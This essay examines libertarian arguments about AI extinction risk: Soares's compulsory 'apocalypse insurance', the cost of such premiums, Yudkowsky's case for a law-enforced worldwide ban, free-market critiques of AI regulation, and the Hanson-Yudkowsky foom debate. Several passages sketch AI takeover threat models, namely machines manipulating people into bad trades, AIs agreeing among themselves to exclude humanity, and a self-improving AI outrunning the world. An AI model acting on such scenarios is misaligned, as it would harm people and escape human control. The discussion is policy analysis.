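*Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (Soares, 2023) starts from the saying that your right to swing your fists ends where my nose begins, so libertarians can object to being punched without betraying their principles. Soares then imagines a neighbor whose factory fills the air with lead dust and endangers a child's health. Hiring mercenaries to close the factory could start a small war, so a common libertarian answer is to make the owner pay for the harm. If the charge is high enough, the owner will switch to another metal or find a way to contain the dust.

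This works only if the owner can pay. Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so they keep the gains from a risky venture while other people bear the largest losses. Soares considers this a subsidy to risk, and he calls taking such risks uninsured "theft with extra steps". He would make insurance compulsory. Suppose each of a hundred people has a 1 per cent chance of causing damage worth ten times what they own. If each puts a tenth of their wealth into a pool, it can pay for one accident, which is the number expected on average.

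Ordinary insurance cannot cover extinction. An insurer would sell the policy for almost nothing, because it would never have to pay a claim. Extropians had run into this problem when discussing asteroids. Damien Sullivan (2011), in *libertarian (asteroid) defense*, asked who would buy insurance against the end of the world and who would be there to pay or collect. The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, had suggested compensating the estates of people who die from a risk. People could then sell the right to that payment while alive. But extinction would leave no estates to compensate, so nobody would buy the right.

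Soares therefore wants AI companies to pay everyone they endanger in advance. This is less like insurance than like buying permission.

### What the premium would cost

Suppose an AI project has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and people would accept that risk in return for compensation at a rate of $1 million per life. Each person would receive $10,000, and the total for 8.2 billion people would be $82 trillion. An AI company with revenue of $68 billion a year would need about 1,200 years of revenue to pay it.

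| Chance of killing everyone | Payment per person | Total | Years of revenue at $68 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1 | $8.2 billion | 0.12 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 | $82 billion | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $8.2 trillion | 120 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $82 trillion | 1,200 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $820 trillion | 12,000 |

A whole year's revenue would cover the company's premium only if the risk were about 1 in 120,000 or lower. Hardly anyone who worries about superintelligence thinks the risk is that low, so a premium based on their estimates would work as a ban.

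The price of a life is just as open to dispute. One commenter on Soares's essay would have accepted a 16 per cent chance of death for $1 million, or $6.25 million per life. At that price, the bill for a 1 per cent risk is over $500 trillion. But the same commenter would have refused any sum if they already had $50 million, and pointed out that a single rich person could therefore make a project uninsurable. If a court set the price instead, the company could endanger people who had never agreed to the risk. Consequentialists can accept that, but it is awkward for anyone who objects to AI companies because the companies never asked permission.

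Another commenter got a much smaller bill by valuing the world at twenty years of its economic output. The commenter used a 0.38 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse before 2100, an estimate from forecasters with strong records, and spread the payments over 77 years. The result was about $100 billion a year, roughly one and a half times the revenue assumed above. This calculation values a life at only about a quarter of a million dollars, and the commenter called it a vast underestimate.

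People who expect to benefit from AI might ask for less compensation, and someone with a fatal disease might ask for none. Soares would let companies pay partly with a share of what their technology earns. The second commenter thought this loophole made the plan almost worthless. OpenAI could announce that it would keep 9 per cent of the universe instead of 10 and count the difference as its premium. That 1 per cent would be worth far more than $100 billion on paper, but nothing would change in practice. Yet without the loophole, the premium could block a project with a 0.38 per cent chance of destroying the world and a 99 per cent chance of creating a utopia. Soares agreed that the proposal was underspecified. He had only wanted to show that a company that imposes risks it cannot pay for is taking something from other people.

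### Who sets the estimate

Soares suggests that society could estimate the risk with large prediction markets, where people bet real money on future events. But nobody who bet on extinction could collect. Econlib describes a way around this that it calls "uninsurance," in which the person who expects disaster gets the money now and repays it with interest if the world survives. Such bets are possible, but a court could learn little about the danger from their interest rate. Extinction would wipe out the lender's other investments too, so the lender has no reason to charge extra for it. The rate would mostly reflect ordinary interest rates and doubts about whether the borrower would repay.

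Insurers are good at pricing more familiar dangers. The Institute for Law & AI says they act as private regulators because they save money when their customers have fewer accidents. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor driving. They can also learn from many past crashes, whereas human extinction has no precedent. In Soares's plan, the money goes straight to the public, so no insurer would profit from making AI safer.

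That leaves courts or officials to choose the number. A commenter who explained the hardline libertarian position objected that this would punish people for harm they were expected to cause. Lawmakers could abuse that discretion to suppress activities that ought to thrive in a free society. Another warned that anyone who wants to restrict somebody's liberty can make up an externality. A religious majority, for example, could charge gay people for the risk that God will destroy the city.

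One reply was that courts can settle how much a polluter owes, but libertarianism needs some shared view of what causes what. Refusing to pay for litter that you admit harms wildlife is different from denying that God will punish anyone for gay sex, because the denial disputes whether the harm will happen. Much of the dispute over AI is also about whether the harm will happen at all. Soares thinks billing the companies is reasonable whatever a person's ideology. He may be right, but a libertarian who puts the risk at one in a million would send a bill 100,000 times smaller than one who puts it at 10 per cent.

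### Cars, planes and power plants

A right not to be put at risk could forbid nearly everything, since every driver might kill a pedestrian. Soares's version avoids this by charging for risks instead of banning them. If a life is valued at $1 million, a driver with a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of killing a stranger owes $20 a year. A power plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people owes $10,000 a year, and both can easily pay.

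Collecting all these small payments might cost more than the payments are worth. Nozick saw this problem and discussed an alternative from the legal philosopher Charles Fried, in which people let one another impose normal risks because everyone gains the same freedom. This is a good defense of driving but a poor one of building superintelligence, because a few companies would impose a risk that almost nobody else could impose on them in return.

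Nozick still could not say how large a risk has to be before it violates a right. He considered multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity and drawing a line at some value, but natural-rights theorists hold that stealing even a penny is a violation, so they have no obvious place to draw it. Some libertarians would ignore trivial harms. A column from the Mises Institute reports the political theorist Mulkeen's objection that if a valuable activity can outweigh a small violation, rights begin to look less important than social benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* describes a more promising answer from the philosopher Eric Mack. He argues that people own their bodies partly so that they can use them, and they could hardly do anything if every speck of pollution counted as an assault, so a good theory gives them some "elbow room". No sensible amount of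 elbow room would cover a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, but a chance of 1 in 100,000 is much harder to judge.

Other libertarians limit the use of force in a way that would protect AI companies. A commenter on Soares's essay quoted Murray Rothbard, an influential anarchist economist, who held that people may use force only against a threat that is "palpable, immediate, and direct". Rothbard feared that allowing force against vague future threats would excuse every kind of tyranny. Walter Block, who follows Rothbard, considers it legitimate to impose the risks of nuclear power and of planes flying overhead. The commenter took these views as evidence against Rothbard and Block's theory of rights, but they also show that a hardline libertarian can reject Soares's argument without contradiction.

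Another writer the commenter quoted argued that people who fear falling planes can move somewhere safer. That argument doesn't carry over to a superintelligence, because nobody can move away from one. Rothbard's demand for an overt act is also hard to satisfy in time if the first unmistakable sign of danger comes when the machine is already beyond control. His worry about tyranny still applies, because a government allowed to act on predictions can act on bad predictions.

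Some dangers from AI might not violate anyone's rights. One commenter imagined machines that gradually become better than people at every job and outbid them for land and other resources, until people have nothing left. If every sale was voluntary, a strict libertarian has no grounds for complaint. A more optimistic commenter thought secure property rights could protect people, but the first commenter expected clever machines to talk people into bad deals. Soares's principle applies more easily to a machine that kills people for their resources than to one that buys them out.

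### Three tiers of harm

Yudkowsky's rule in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* covers every product, so AI needs no special exemption. The rule leaves dangers to informed customers to the market, dangers to bystanders to local law, and worldwide dangers to treaties. It does not rely on a right to compensation. Cities can adopt different smoking laws because people can choose where to live, but moving would not protect anyone from a superintelligence built in Iceland.

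The top tier also includes greenhouse gases, which harm people on the other side of the world, so a libertarian who uses this rule to justify an AI treaty has a hard time objecting to a climate treaty in principle. The rule also sorts products by how far away they can kill but sets no minimum probability that they will. A laboratory with a one in a trillion chance of starting a pandemic would therefore need a treaty too, unless Yudkowsky added a threshold, and then he would face Nozick's problem. Even with a treaty, governments could license AI development instead of stopping it. Yudkowsky's argument for a ban depends on his belief that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

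Some commenters on the essay thought Yudkowsky was too dismissive of local action. He argues that shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity, because everyone would still die, just slightly later. One commenter replied that if Google's AI lab closed while it was in the lead, the world might gain months to pass laws or make progress on safety. Local bans could also persuade other places to follow. If a short delay is valuable, as many supporters of a pause believe, a libertarian who accepts the danger has a reason to support some national rules even without a treaty.

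### Lawful and unlawful force

The essay came out in April 2026, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Yudkowsky wrote it to explain why people who believe AI companies may kill everyone should still oppose such attacks. His practical argument is that the attacks do not work, because if one removed an executive or ruined a company, others would buy the same chips and carry on. Only a rule that applied everywhere, he says, could stop them.

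He admits that this rule would rest on force, but force that people can foresee and avoid. In a well-run country, that force comes from a few sources, such as the state and the city, whose rules people can learn. A person with a firebomb adds a danger that nobody can foresee. Under a ban, Altman would have to fear only the law, and he could avoid its penalties by not building a superintelligence.

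Predictable force can still be unjust, as Yudkowsky accepts. A peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest can also avoid violence by complying. In *Rights, Uncertainty, and State Capacity*, Billy Christmas quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who similarly thought she might feel as safe in a place "rather smoothly run by the Mafia" as many people do under governments. So Yudkowsky has a good argument that a ban should take the form of law, but he needs a separate argument that anyone has the right to impose it. Soares's account of AI development as a kind of theft could provide one.

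Law can also be separate from the state. One commenter pointed to the English Civil War, when Parliament used force against Charles I and drew its legitimacy from rules the king was breaking rather than from its place in the state. Econlib's *Rules of Laws* similarly questions whether the rule of law requires a single state to provide all of it. Competing legal systems might handle contracts well, but they would be a poor way to stop superintelligence because developers could choose the most lenient one.

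A commenter from Russia raised a more serious difficulty. The commenter wrote that the authorities there design laws so that everyone breaks them and then choose whom to punish. People cannot avoid that kind of lawful violence by learning the rules. Yudkowsky limits his claim to well-run states, but his ban also has to cover badly run ones. A cap on chips would leave officials less discretion than a vague prohibition on dangerous research, though a corrupt government could still plant evidence or invent charges.

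Another commenter doubted that threats would be enough when AI is so profitable and any country or company with enough computing power can defect. Yudkowsky cites the control of nuclear weapons as a precedent, and also to argue that a ban would not require a worldwide tyranny. But according to a comment on a later copy of the essay, countries built that system only after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis. Governments may want similar proof that AI is dangerous, and by the time they have it, a treaty could be too late.

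John K. Clark objected that everyone reading the essay will die within a century without AI, but "with AI maybe not". Yudkowsky expects people who resent the ban to be angry but alive, but Clark may not think that is worth giving up the chance of a much longer life. His willingness to take the risk does not entitle him to impose it on everyone else, but a ban would still take something valuable from people who have harmed nobody.

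### From self-defense to a worldwide ban

Most rights-based libertarians think people may use force before an attacker strikes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the right to restrain people who are about to violate one's rights as part of self-ownership. A commenter on Soares's essay applied this to the example of Bob, who is building a nuclear reactor at home. Bob means no harm, but he is far more confident in his safety precautions than his neighbors are. The commenter thought the neighbors could rightly stop him by force if a reasonable person would expect serious harm, preferably after showing their evidence to others. If Bob wanted to continue, he could ask a trusted group of inspectors to approve the project.

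Nozick thought some people who lose a freedom for the sake of others' safety should be compensated. For example, a person with epilepsy who is banned from driving might never have hurt anyone and now has to pay for taxis. But Nozick saw no reason to compensate people for being stopped from playing Russian roulette on others, or manufacturers for being forbidden to use a very dangerous process. If building superintelligence is like Russian roulette, governments could stop a reckless company without owing it compensation.

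A worldwide ban would go further than Soares's insurance principle, because it would stop a company even if it paid everyone enough. Limits on chips would also restrict people who wanted them for harmless research, who resemble the epileptic driver more than the roulette player. Nozick defends the state in a similar way. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he thought a dominant protection agency could forbid people to enforce their own rights because private enforcement was so risky, but it had to compensate them. Jared Warren's *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) argues that the attempt fails at every step. If Warren is right, a libertarian who starts from natural rights needs another justification for the states that would enforce the ban.

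Airstrikes are the hardest part to defend. A strike on an illegal datacenter could kill a cleaner who had no say in what the computers did. On the strictest view of self-ownership, it is wrong even to push an innocent person gently to the ground to save ten lives. Nozick left open whether rights could be violated to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", and human extinction would surely qualify. But a libertarian who sets aside the cleaner's rights to prevent extinction is making an exception, even if Nozick might have allowed it. Michael Huemer had not thought there were any very strong arguments against libertarianism, but in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020) he found it hard to answer the argument that existential risks call for "a pretty intrusive state".

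Soares objects to reckless AI development on libertarian grounds and supports a shutdown enforced by states, but he does not present that shutdown as the libertarian ideal. He would prefer a world where people refused to trade with any AI company that had not paid for the risk it imposed. A commenter asked why companies would agree to this, and how anyone with the power to jail researchers would differ from a state. Soares's ideal relies on exclusion from trade instead of jail. Exclusion could be a severe penalty for a company that has to buy chips and electricity, but one supplier could undo the boycott by breaking it. Soares doubts that the world could organize such a boycott, while states have already cooperated to control nuclear weapons.

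## The charge of inconsistency from critics of government failure

Free-market economists have a standard explanation for why the United States approves drugs slowly, builds too few homes and almost stopped building nuclear plants. An official who approves a drug that kills people may lose their job, while hardly anyone blames an official for deaths that an earlier approval would have prevented. Homeowners who dislike a planned apartment block come to the public meeting about it, but the people who would have lived there do not. Many of those who want strong limits on AI have accepted and repeated this explanation for years. Their critics ask why they expect AI regulation to work better, when the officials in charge would answer to the same politicians and hear from the same lobbyists.

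Maxwell Tabarrok made this case in an April 2024 essay. He accepts that AI could be dangerous and that competition may push companies to move too fast. But he considers this only half an argument for regulation, because advocates also need reason to believe governments would do better. Daniel Kokotajlo, who found the essay frustrating, replied that people like Yudkowsky know that regulation often stifles progress or ends in regulatory capture, but support regulating AI because they expect the outcome without regulation to be even worse. He asked Tabarrok what he thought would happen if nobody regulated AGI, a question the essay hardly discusses.

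### Short horizons

Nearly all the harm from an existential risk falls outside any one country's borders and after its current leaders have left office, so Tabarrok expects governments to ignore such risks. He points to the debts they leave to future taxpayers and the billions they spend subsidizing fossil fuels while avoiding a carbon tax.

The comparison with climate change is weaker than it looks. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and gets a small share of the benefit. But a US government that cared only about Americans would still have good reason to stop a domestic company from causing human extinction, because every American would die, even though they would be only about 4 per cent of the dead. The point about elections depends on timing, since senators can leave a danger thirty years away to their successors, but not one that may arrive within a six-year term.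 Seth Herd, a commenter, added that officials have children and grandchildren, and that very few officials understood the argument about extinction, so their indifference did not show how they would act if they understood it.

Another commenter, cousin_it, asked why anyone would rather trust companies that care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok repeated his example of the retiring farmer and said that a politician at the end of a term has no such reason to protect the future. But a company's share price, unlike the price of a farm, may leave out most of the harm that its owners' choices could do. So while Tabarrok's point about horizons is a reason to expect little from governments, it is not much of a reason to expect more from companies. cousin_it also thought the argument about politicians proved too much, because if they served only themselves, they would obey the highest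 bidder as soon as they were elected, and democracy would be pointless.

### Organized interests

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Amy Klobuchar asked about royalties for local news, and Marsha Blackburn asked about royalties for the country singer Garth Brooks. Richard Blumenthal read out Sam Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant "the effect on jobs". Tabarrok concluded that the senators had learned only that fear of AI could help them advance causes they already supported.

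Dean Ball's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in Hyperdimensional, described how an agency could develop in the same way. He imagined working for the Frontier Model Division, which a 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 would have set up to receive safety paperwork from AI developers. No catastrophe comes, so the staff have little to do and want to prove their worth. Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions demand action. The Division has no authority over schools, but it does regulate the largest general models, which will probably also be the best tutors. It re-examines a company's safety certificate, decides the assurances are not quite reasonable, and asks for internal records or supports a lawsuit. The next year, grateful legislators give it more staff and wider powers.

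The story doesn't depend on corruption or a badly written law. Ball also noticed that the draft let the Division change the computing threshold for fine-tuned models, which are existing models adapted with further training. The Division could therefore have extended its reach to small makers of educational or legal software without a new law.

A reader of Hyperdimensional shared all these concerns and still favored a minimal set of rules. The reader argued that there would be a scandal sooner or later, and that politicians without an AI agency to rely on would panic and write broader and worse rules. Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, where he compares the likely panic to the effect of the September 11 attacks on aviation. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* uses the same example to argue the opposite, that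 sensible guardrails create an apparatus that then keeps growing. The United States already had an aviation regulator in 2001, but airport security still expanded vastly. Early rules are therefore more likely to prevent an overreaction by preventing the disaster than by giving politicians an agency to rely on.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Sincere campaigners can help self-interested companies without meaning to. The economist Bruce Yandle called this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists", a reference to American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and the leading AI companies to possible bootleggers. It accepts that many of the advocates are sincere.

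The companies have a motive to seek rules that favour them, since five or six of them have taken turns in the lead, another ten are close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. They also have the means, because officials who do not understand the models must rely on the companies' experts when they write the rules. In the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now*, John Cochrane says the last thing a company wants after putting $100 billion into a model with a half-life of about six months is for somebody else to build on its idea.

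A rule with fixed costs could help the leading developers. Alexander guesses that safety testing would cost a large developer about $25 million. That is 0.1 per cent of a $25 billion training run, but it would add 50 per cent to the cost of a $50 million one. SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act therefore applied only to developers who spent at least $100 million on training. The same tests would still add 25 per cent to the cost of a $100 million run, so the threshold protects small startups better than it protects medium-sized rivals.

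In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Peter Salib (2025) defends both bills, although he is skeptical of AI regulation in general and thinks the average AI bill is horrible. The RAISE Act required a published safety plan and appropriate safeguards against disasters that kill more than 100 people or cost more than $1 billion. Companies would choose the safeguards themselves, and fines would range from $10 million to $30 million. Salib complains that critics such as Ball agree that catastrophic risks call for targeted laws but oppose every actual one for faults that all laws share, such as vague terms and overstretched enforcers. This is a good reply to complaints about drafting, but it does not answer Ball's story about the teachers' unions, in which the trouble starts years after a reasonable law has passed.

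The R Street Institute prefers private governance of AI by insurers, standards bodies and other organizations that would lose business if their assurances proved false. This could work well for customers who want a reliable product. But extinction would mostly kill people who had never bought anything from the developer responsible, and a reckless developer could look for a lenient certifier. The institute mentions credit-rating agencies as a model. Issuers paid those agencies for their ratings, and before 2008 the agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

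Kokotajlo took regulatory capture as seriously as the critics did. In the discussion under Tabarrok's essay, he recalled calling it the most likely scenario and said it had made him question whether his work was helping. The policies being considered at the time mostly involved testing models and fixing the problems found. He feared that they would turn into a pause for everyone except the big companies that most needed one, and that fear was part of why he left OpenAI. He would have welcomed a general pause, partly because a simple rule is harder to capture, but he thought the companies were too powerful to let it happen.

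His minimal proposal would require companies to tell the public what their internal systems could do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project, and to publish their reasons for believing that their AIs had the intended goals. His maximal proposal would confine AGI research to a single United Nations project, whose member countries would vote on each major training run. A disclosure rule gives officials few favors to hand out, so a company has less to gain from capturing it. The United Nations project would give governments control of the whole technology, which is what Tabarrok most fears. A worldwide halt is an unlikely goal for a bootlegger, because the leading companies would lose the most from it.

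### Governments in the race

Tabarrok expects governments to restrict private AI while racing to use it in weapons, policing and propaganda. He thinks they treated nuclear technology in much the same way, holding back civilian reactors while building enough bombs to threaten civilization. He therefore thinks even people who want AI to develop more slowly should hesitate to support government control, because it might delay new medicines more than new weapons.

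The commenter quetzal_rainbow replied that leaving companies alone would not keep governments out, since OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had already attracted government attention. Stopping governments from building dangerous AI requires a law against it, which is itself regulation. Armed forces buy AI from private companies, so limiting the largest commercial models would probably slow some military uses too.

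The objection is strongest against modest laws. A state law like SB 1047 could not bind the Pentagon, whereas the halt Yudkowsky proposed has no exception for armies. But a worldwide halt requires self-restraint from the governments with the strongest reasons to race. Yudkowsky cites nuclear arms control as a precedent, but the United States and the Soviet Union each already had thousands of warheads when they agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972. A race to superintelligence might end before governments could reach a similar agreement.

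### What became of environmental review

Tabarrok's most detailed example is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which since 1970 has required American federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. He regards the movement behind it as about the most successful that AI safety campaigners could hope to match. The law restricts the government itself, so politicians' ordinary interests cannot easily explain why it passed. Yet it now obstructs the move away from fossil fuels. According to Tabarrok, it exempts oil and gas but not solar or wind farms, and highways but not high-speed rail. The paperwork also hurts a small clean-fuel company much more than it hurts Shell.

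Tabarrok answered the objection that advocates want only specific rules by saying that environmentalists had also won the specific powers they asked for, which other interests then used for new purposes. He added that campaigning for one careful rule spreads fear of AI, which others can use to promote bad rules.

In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Richard Ngo (2025) blamed environmentalists for blocking nuclear power, new housing and golden rice, which is engineered to supply vitamin A. He also credited them with bringing money to solar power, and told his audience to discount his claims by about 20 per cent. He then imagined AI safety campaigners doing comparable damage. Restricting open models could stall research into how models work, and concentrating control of AI in a few hands could make it easier for an AI to take over. Badly designed rules could also make it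 harder to use new safety techniques.

NEPA did its damage mainly through delay. Environmentalists wanted some things built quickly, so delay defeated their purpose, but people who want more time before superintelligence might be content with an equally slow process for AI. The exemptions are more worrying for them, because a law that slowed small developers but spared the military and the largest companies would have most of the drawbacks of a pause and few of the benefits. Much of NEPA's delay comes from the risk that a project's opponents will sue, and both bills that Salib defends ruled out private suits.

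One law is also a small sample. The same movement helped win the Clean Air Act of 1970, which made American air much cleaner. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they later phased out most of those chemicals. Ozone loss was the kind of slow, global danger that Tabarrok expects governments to neglect. However, giving up superintelligence would cost much more than giving up those chemicals, which was cheap.

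### Time to learn

Cochrane advises waiting until a technology has caused recognizable problems and then regulating those. *Cochrane's Law*, by Chand Sooran, quotes Cochrane's 2024 essay on AI at length. "There has always been time to learn", Cochrane writes, and he doubts that a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules for a Boeing 737 without killing air travel. He also lists societies that suffered from too much caution, including China, which banned ocean voyages in 1430, and Europe, which rejected genetically modified crops. He argues in the conclusion, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, that if nobody can foresee what AI will do to a complex society, regulators cannot steer it either. He would rely on competition and the rule of law.

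The historical record cannot show whether there will be time to learn about superintelligence. It can only include technologies that humanity survived, so it would look the same whether or not some future technology could kill everyone. Ignorance is also a problem for both sides, because if officials cannot predict what a superintelligence will do, neither can the company that builds it.

Cochrane makes an exception of his own for gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. He believes that an engineered virus almost certainly caused the last pandemic, and concludes that this research was "the one needing regulating". The virus's origin is still disputed, but if he is right, waiting for experience before regulating led to millions of deaths, and a rule made beforehand would have been justified even if it had prevented a good deal of research. He seems to treat AI differently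 because he considers its dangers vague beside those of a pandemic or a nuclear war, so the disagreement is more about AI than about government.

In 2026 Cochrane told the Cato Institute that supporters of a regulation should identify a market failure, show how the rule would fix it, and explain how they would avoid the usual failures of regulators. Economists usually apply this test to proposed regulations. He was answering economists who wanted to steer AI's effects on jobs, and he thought they hadn't identified a market failure. Advocates who fear extinction can easily identify one, since killing bystanders is an externality, but the other two steps are harder. Cochrane also warned that if officials had to approve models before release, they would soon be checking the models' answers about the 2020 election. That is a serious objection to a licensing agency, but a limit on chips would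 give officials no reason to read a model's answers.

### Contradiction, selective evidence and naivety

Critics often treat three complaints about advocates of AI regulation as one, accusing them of contradicting themselves, choosing their evidence and being naive about how laws work in practice. The charge of contradiction is the easiest to answer. Suppose government rules achieve their purpose only one time in ten. A housing rule that costs $500 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if it worked isn't worthwhile, because it prevents only $100 million of damage on average. A rule with the same poor odds could still be worthwhile if it might save everyone's life. Tabarrok also does not treat government failure as a reason to abolish every government power. Tabarrok's LessWrong page lists a post titled "We Need Major, But Not Radical, FDA Reform", about the agency that approves American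 drugs.

High stakes do not answer the worry that regulation will increase the danger, because they also make a backfire worse. Suppose a rule has a 10 per cent chance of removing the risk of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of making extinction certain. If the risk starts at 90 per cent, the chance of success lowers the expected risk by nine percentage points and the chance of failure raises it by one. If the risk starts at 10 per cent, success lowers it by only one point and failure raises it by nine. People who are almost sure of doom can therefore gamble on a rule that more hopeful people should reject, which is the reasoning behind Ngo's warning about desperate measures. Herd thought many LessWrong readers would accept "merely rolling the dice to change anything", but did not share their certainty and worried that regulation might put a less careful developer in the lead.

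Kokotajlo asked Ngo to name the rules he had in mind, and said he himself supported only targeted rules that he thought would work "if implemented well". His question was fair, because the chance of a backfire depends on the rule. *Ninety-five theses on AI*, for example, advises American states against creating a patchwork of AI safety laws but predicts that the most robust governance of AI will work through infrastructure and hardware.

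The charge of selective evidence is partly right. Some advocates argue that clumsy regulation would at least slow AI down, and also call for a treaty that inspectors in many countries would have to enforce precisely for years. They are relying on governments to be bad at one task and very good at another. That could be true, since counting chips is easier than judging drugs, but they have to explain why governments would enforce the treaty well. Critics choose their examples too, as Tabarrok did with NEPA. Alexander complains in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that some people who say safety rules would help China also want to sell China advanced chips, which could cut America's lead in computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold. That is a reasonable complaint about David Sacks, the White House adviser he names, but it does not answer Tabarrok or Ball.

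In the discussion under Tabarrok's essay, Ngo complained that supporters of regulation had not thought very much about how capture might increase the risk from AI. A commenter called Orpheus16 replied that nearly all the policy people they regularly spoke to could name ways in which regulation might do net harm. Ngo did not dispute this. He meant that he had not seen papers, talks or even blog posts on the subject, and said he might have missed them. LessWrong did have *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of very short stories about how rules could go wrong, but its writer was warning supporters of regulation, not speaking for them. Kokotajlo deserves credit for his private doubts, but other people cannot check an argument made in conversation.

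The critics' charge of naivety about implementation holds up best against the replies. In *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, James Broughel observes that effective altruists and longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future) are new to public policy. He fears what a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency called "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rule-making, in which officials adopt a solution before they understand the problem. But he accepts that existential risks may need special and more aggressive measures.

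Even a careful advocate of safety rules can easily underrate their practical effects. Alexander estimated that the rules would add about 1 per cent to training costs. He had allowed for delay and extra staff, but *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* points out that a legal department can slow a company by far more than its share of the payroll. At Facebook, legal staff make up about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent. Advocates who want delay may not mind, but Alexander argued that the rules would cause very little of it. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* describes a further problem, a loop in which attempts to control other people backfire, which makes the planners more worried and leads them to seek still more control.

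Ball's views changed after 2024. He told Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that regulation "invites path dependency", meaning early rules are hard to undo and could lock society into fighting the wrong problem. He also said that governments are best placed to deal with catastrophic risks, and that markets, insurance and liability might not handle very unlikely disasters efficiently. By then he was impressed by the abilities of new reasoning models, and he supported SB 53, the successor to the bill he had opposed. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and protects employees who report violations, which is close to Kokotajlo's minimal proposal.

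## People from the same circles who reject the exception

Dean Ball supported a disclosure law but opposes a ban or a pause. So do several people with much older ties to Yudkowsky. Robin Hanson shared a blog with him, Max More co-founded the movement where Yudkowsky found his first audience, and Peter Thiel gave money to MIRI in its early years. Matthew Barnett comes from effective altruism, where his opposition to slowing AI puts him in a minority. All of them are wary of regulation, but Yudkowsky was too, so wariness alone cannot explain why they reject the exception he makes.

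### Whether one AI project could outrun the world

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about "foom", a sudden leap in an AI's abilities as it improves itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the posts. Both men expected machines to transform the world, and Hanson thought history gave some reason to watch for a jump, within a century, to economic growth a hundred or a thousand times faster. But he doubted that the jump would be local. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes his description of a local explosion, in which a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds a big innovation in AI design and uses it to race ahead.

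Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for improving its own tools and keeps the improvements secret until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, and offered the engineer Douglas Engelbart as a real example. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones from a large community.

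Yudkowsky thought the comparison with Engelbart's team left out the most important change, which is that an AI could redesign the mind that does the research. Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains. He pointed out that a chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the size of a human's, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one person.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI would have to improve to take over. Hanson imagined twenty deep insights, each doubling an AI's power, for a total gain of about a million times (2^20). He thought this was nowhere near enough, because a takeover would require growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky replied that an AI might take some years to reach a critical point, and would then need a further gain of between a hundred and a million times to invent advanced nanotechnology. By that estimate, Hanson's twenty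 insights would be enough to get an AI from the critical point to nanotechnology.

Hanson expected AI developers to share standards, copy one another and depend on the same suppliers, so that no single project got far ahead. If he was right, ordinary law could deal with AI. He compared an AI to a pit bull, which a neighbor should be allowed to raise only if they can pay for any injuries it causes. Developers would likewise have to show that they could pay for plausible harms, perhaps by buying insurance. Insurers would test for dangers and slow development where necessary. Soares later proposed something similar, but to show that AI companies could never afford the bill. Hanson's proposal depends on his expectation that insurers could cover the harms.

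Hanson also thought that talk of a winner-take-all race could help cause one. If rivals believe that the first to succeed will rule everyone, they have reason to stop trading and sharing, and perhaps to attack. In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted a private project to build a friendly AI before anyone built a dangerous one. Hanson warned that others would see such a plan as an act of war. The later proposal for a worldwide halt relies on the same belief that one AI could overpower everybody. Hanson wrote that if most people shared this belief, governments would probably regulate AI severely, "like nukes today".

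Yudkowsky pointed out a gap in Hanson's answer. Even if no AI outran the other AIs, together they could outrun humanity and agree to exclude people. Hanson replied that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would not risk those institutions by robbing humans. Historical evidence only partly supports this. European states kept treaties and enforced property law among themselves while they took land from the peoples they colonized.

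Later events have favored Hanson on one point. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought that computing power had mattered far more than Yudkowsky expected. This makes it harder for a small team to win with a clever idea, and several companies have taken turns in the lead. But by 2026 the leading companies thought they might soon automate AI research, which is the feedback loop Yudkowsky described, so the years before such automation are a poor test of his argument.

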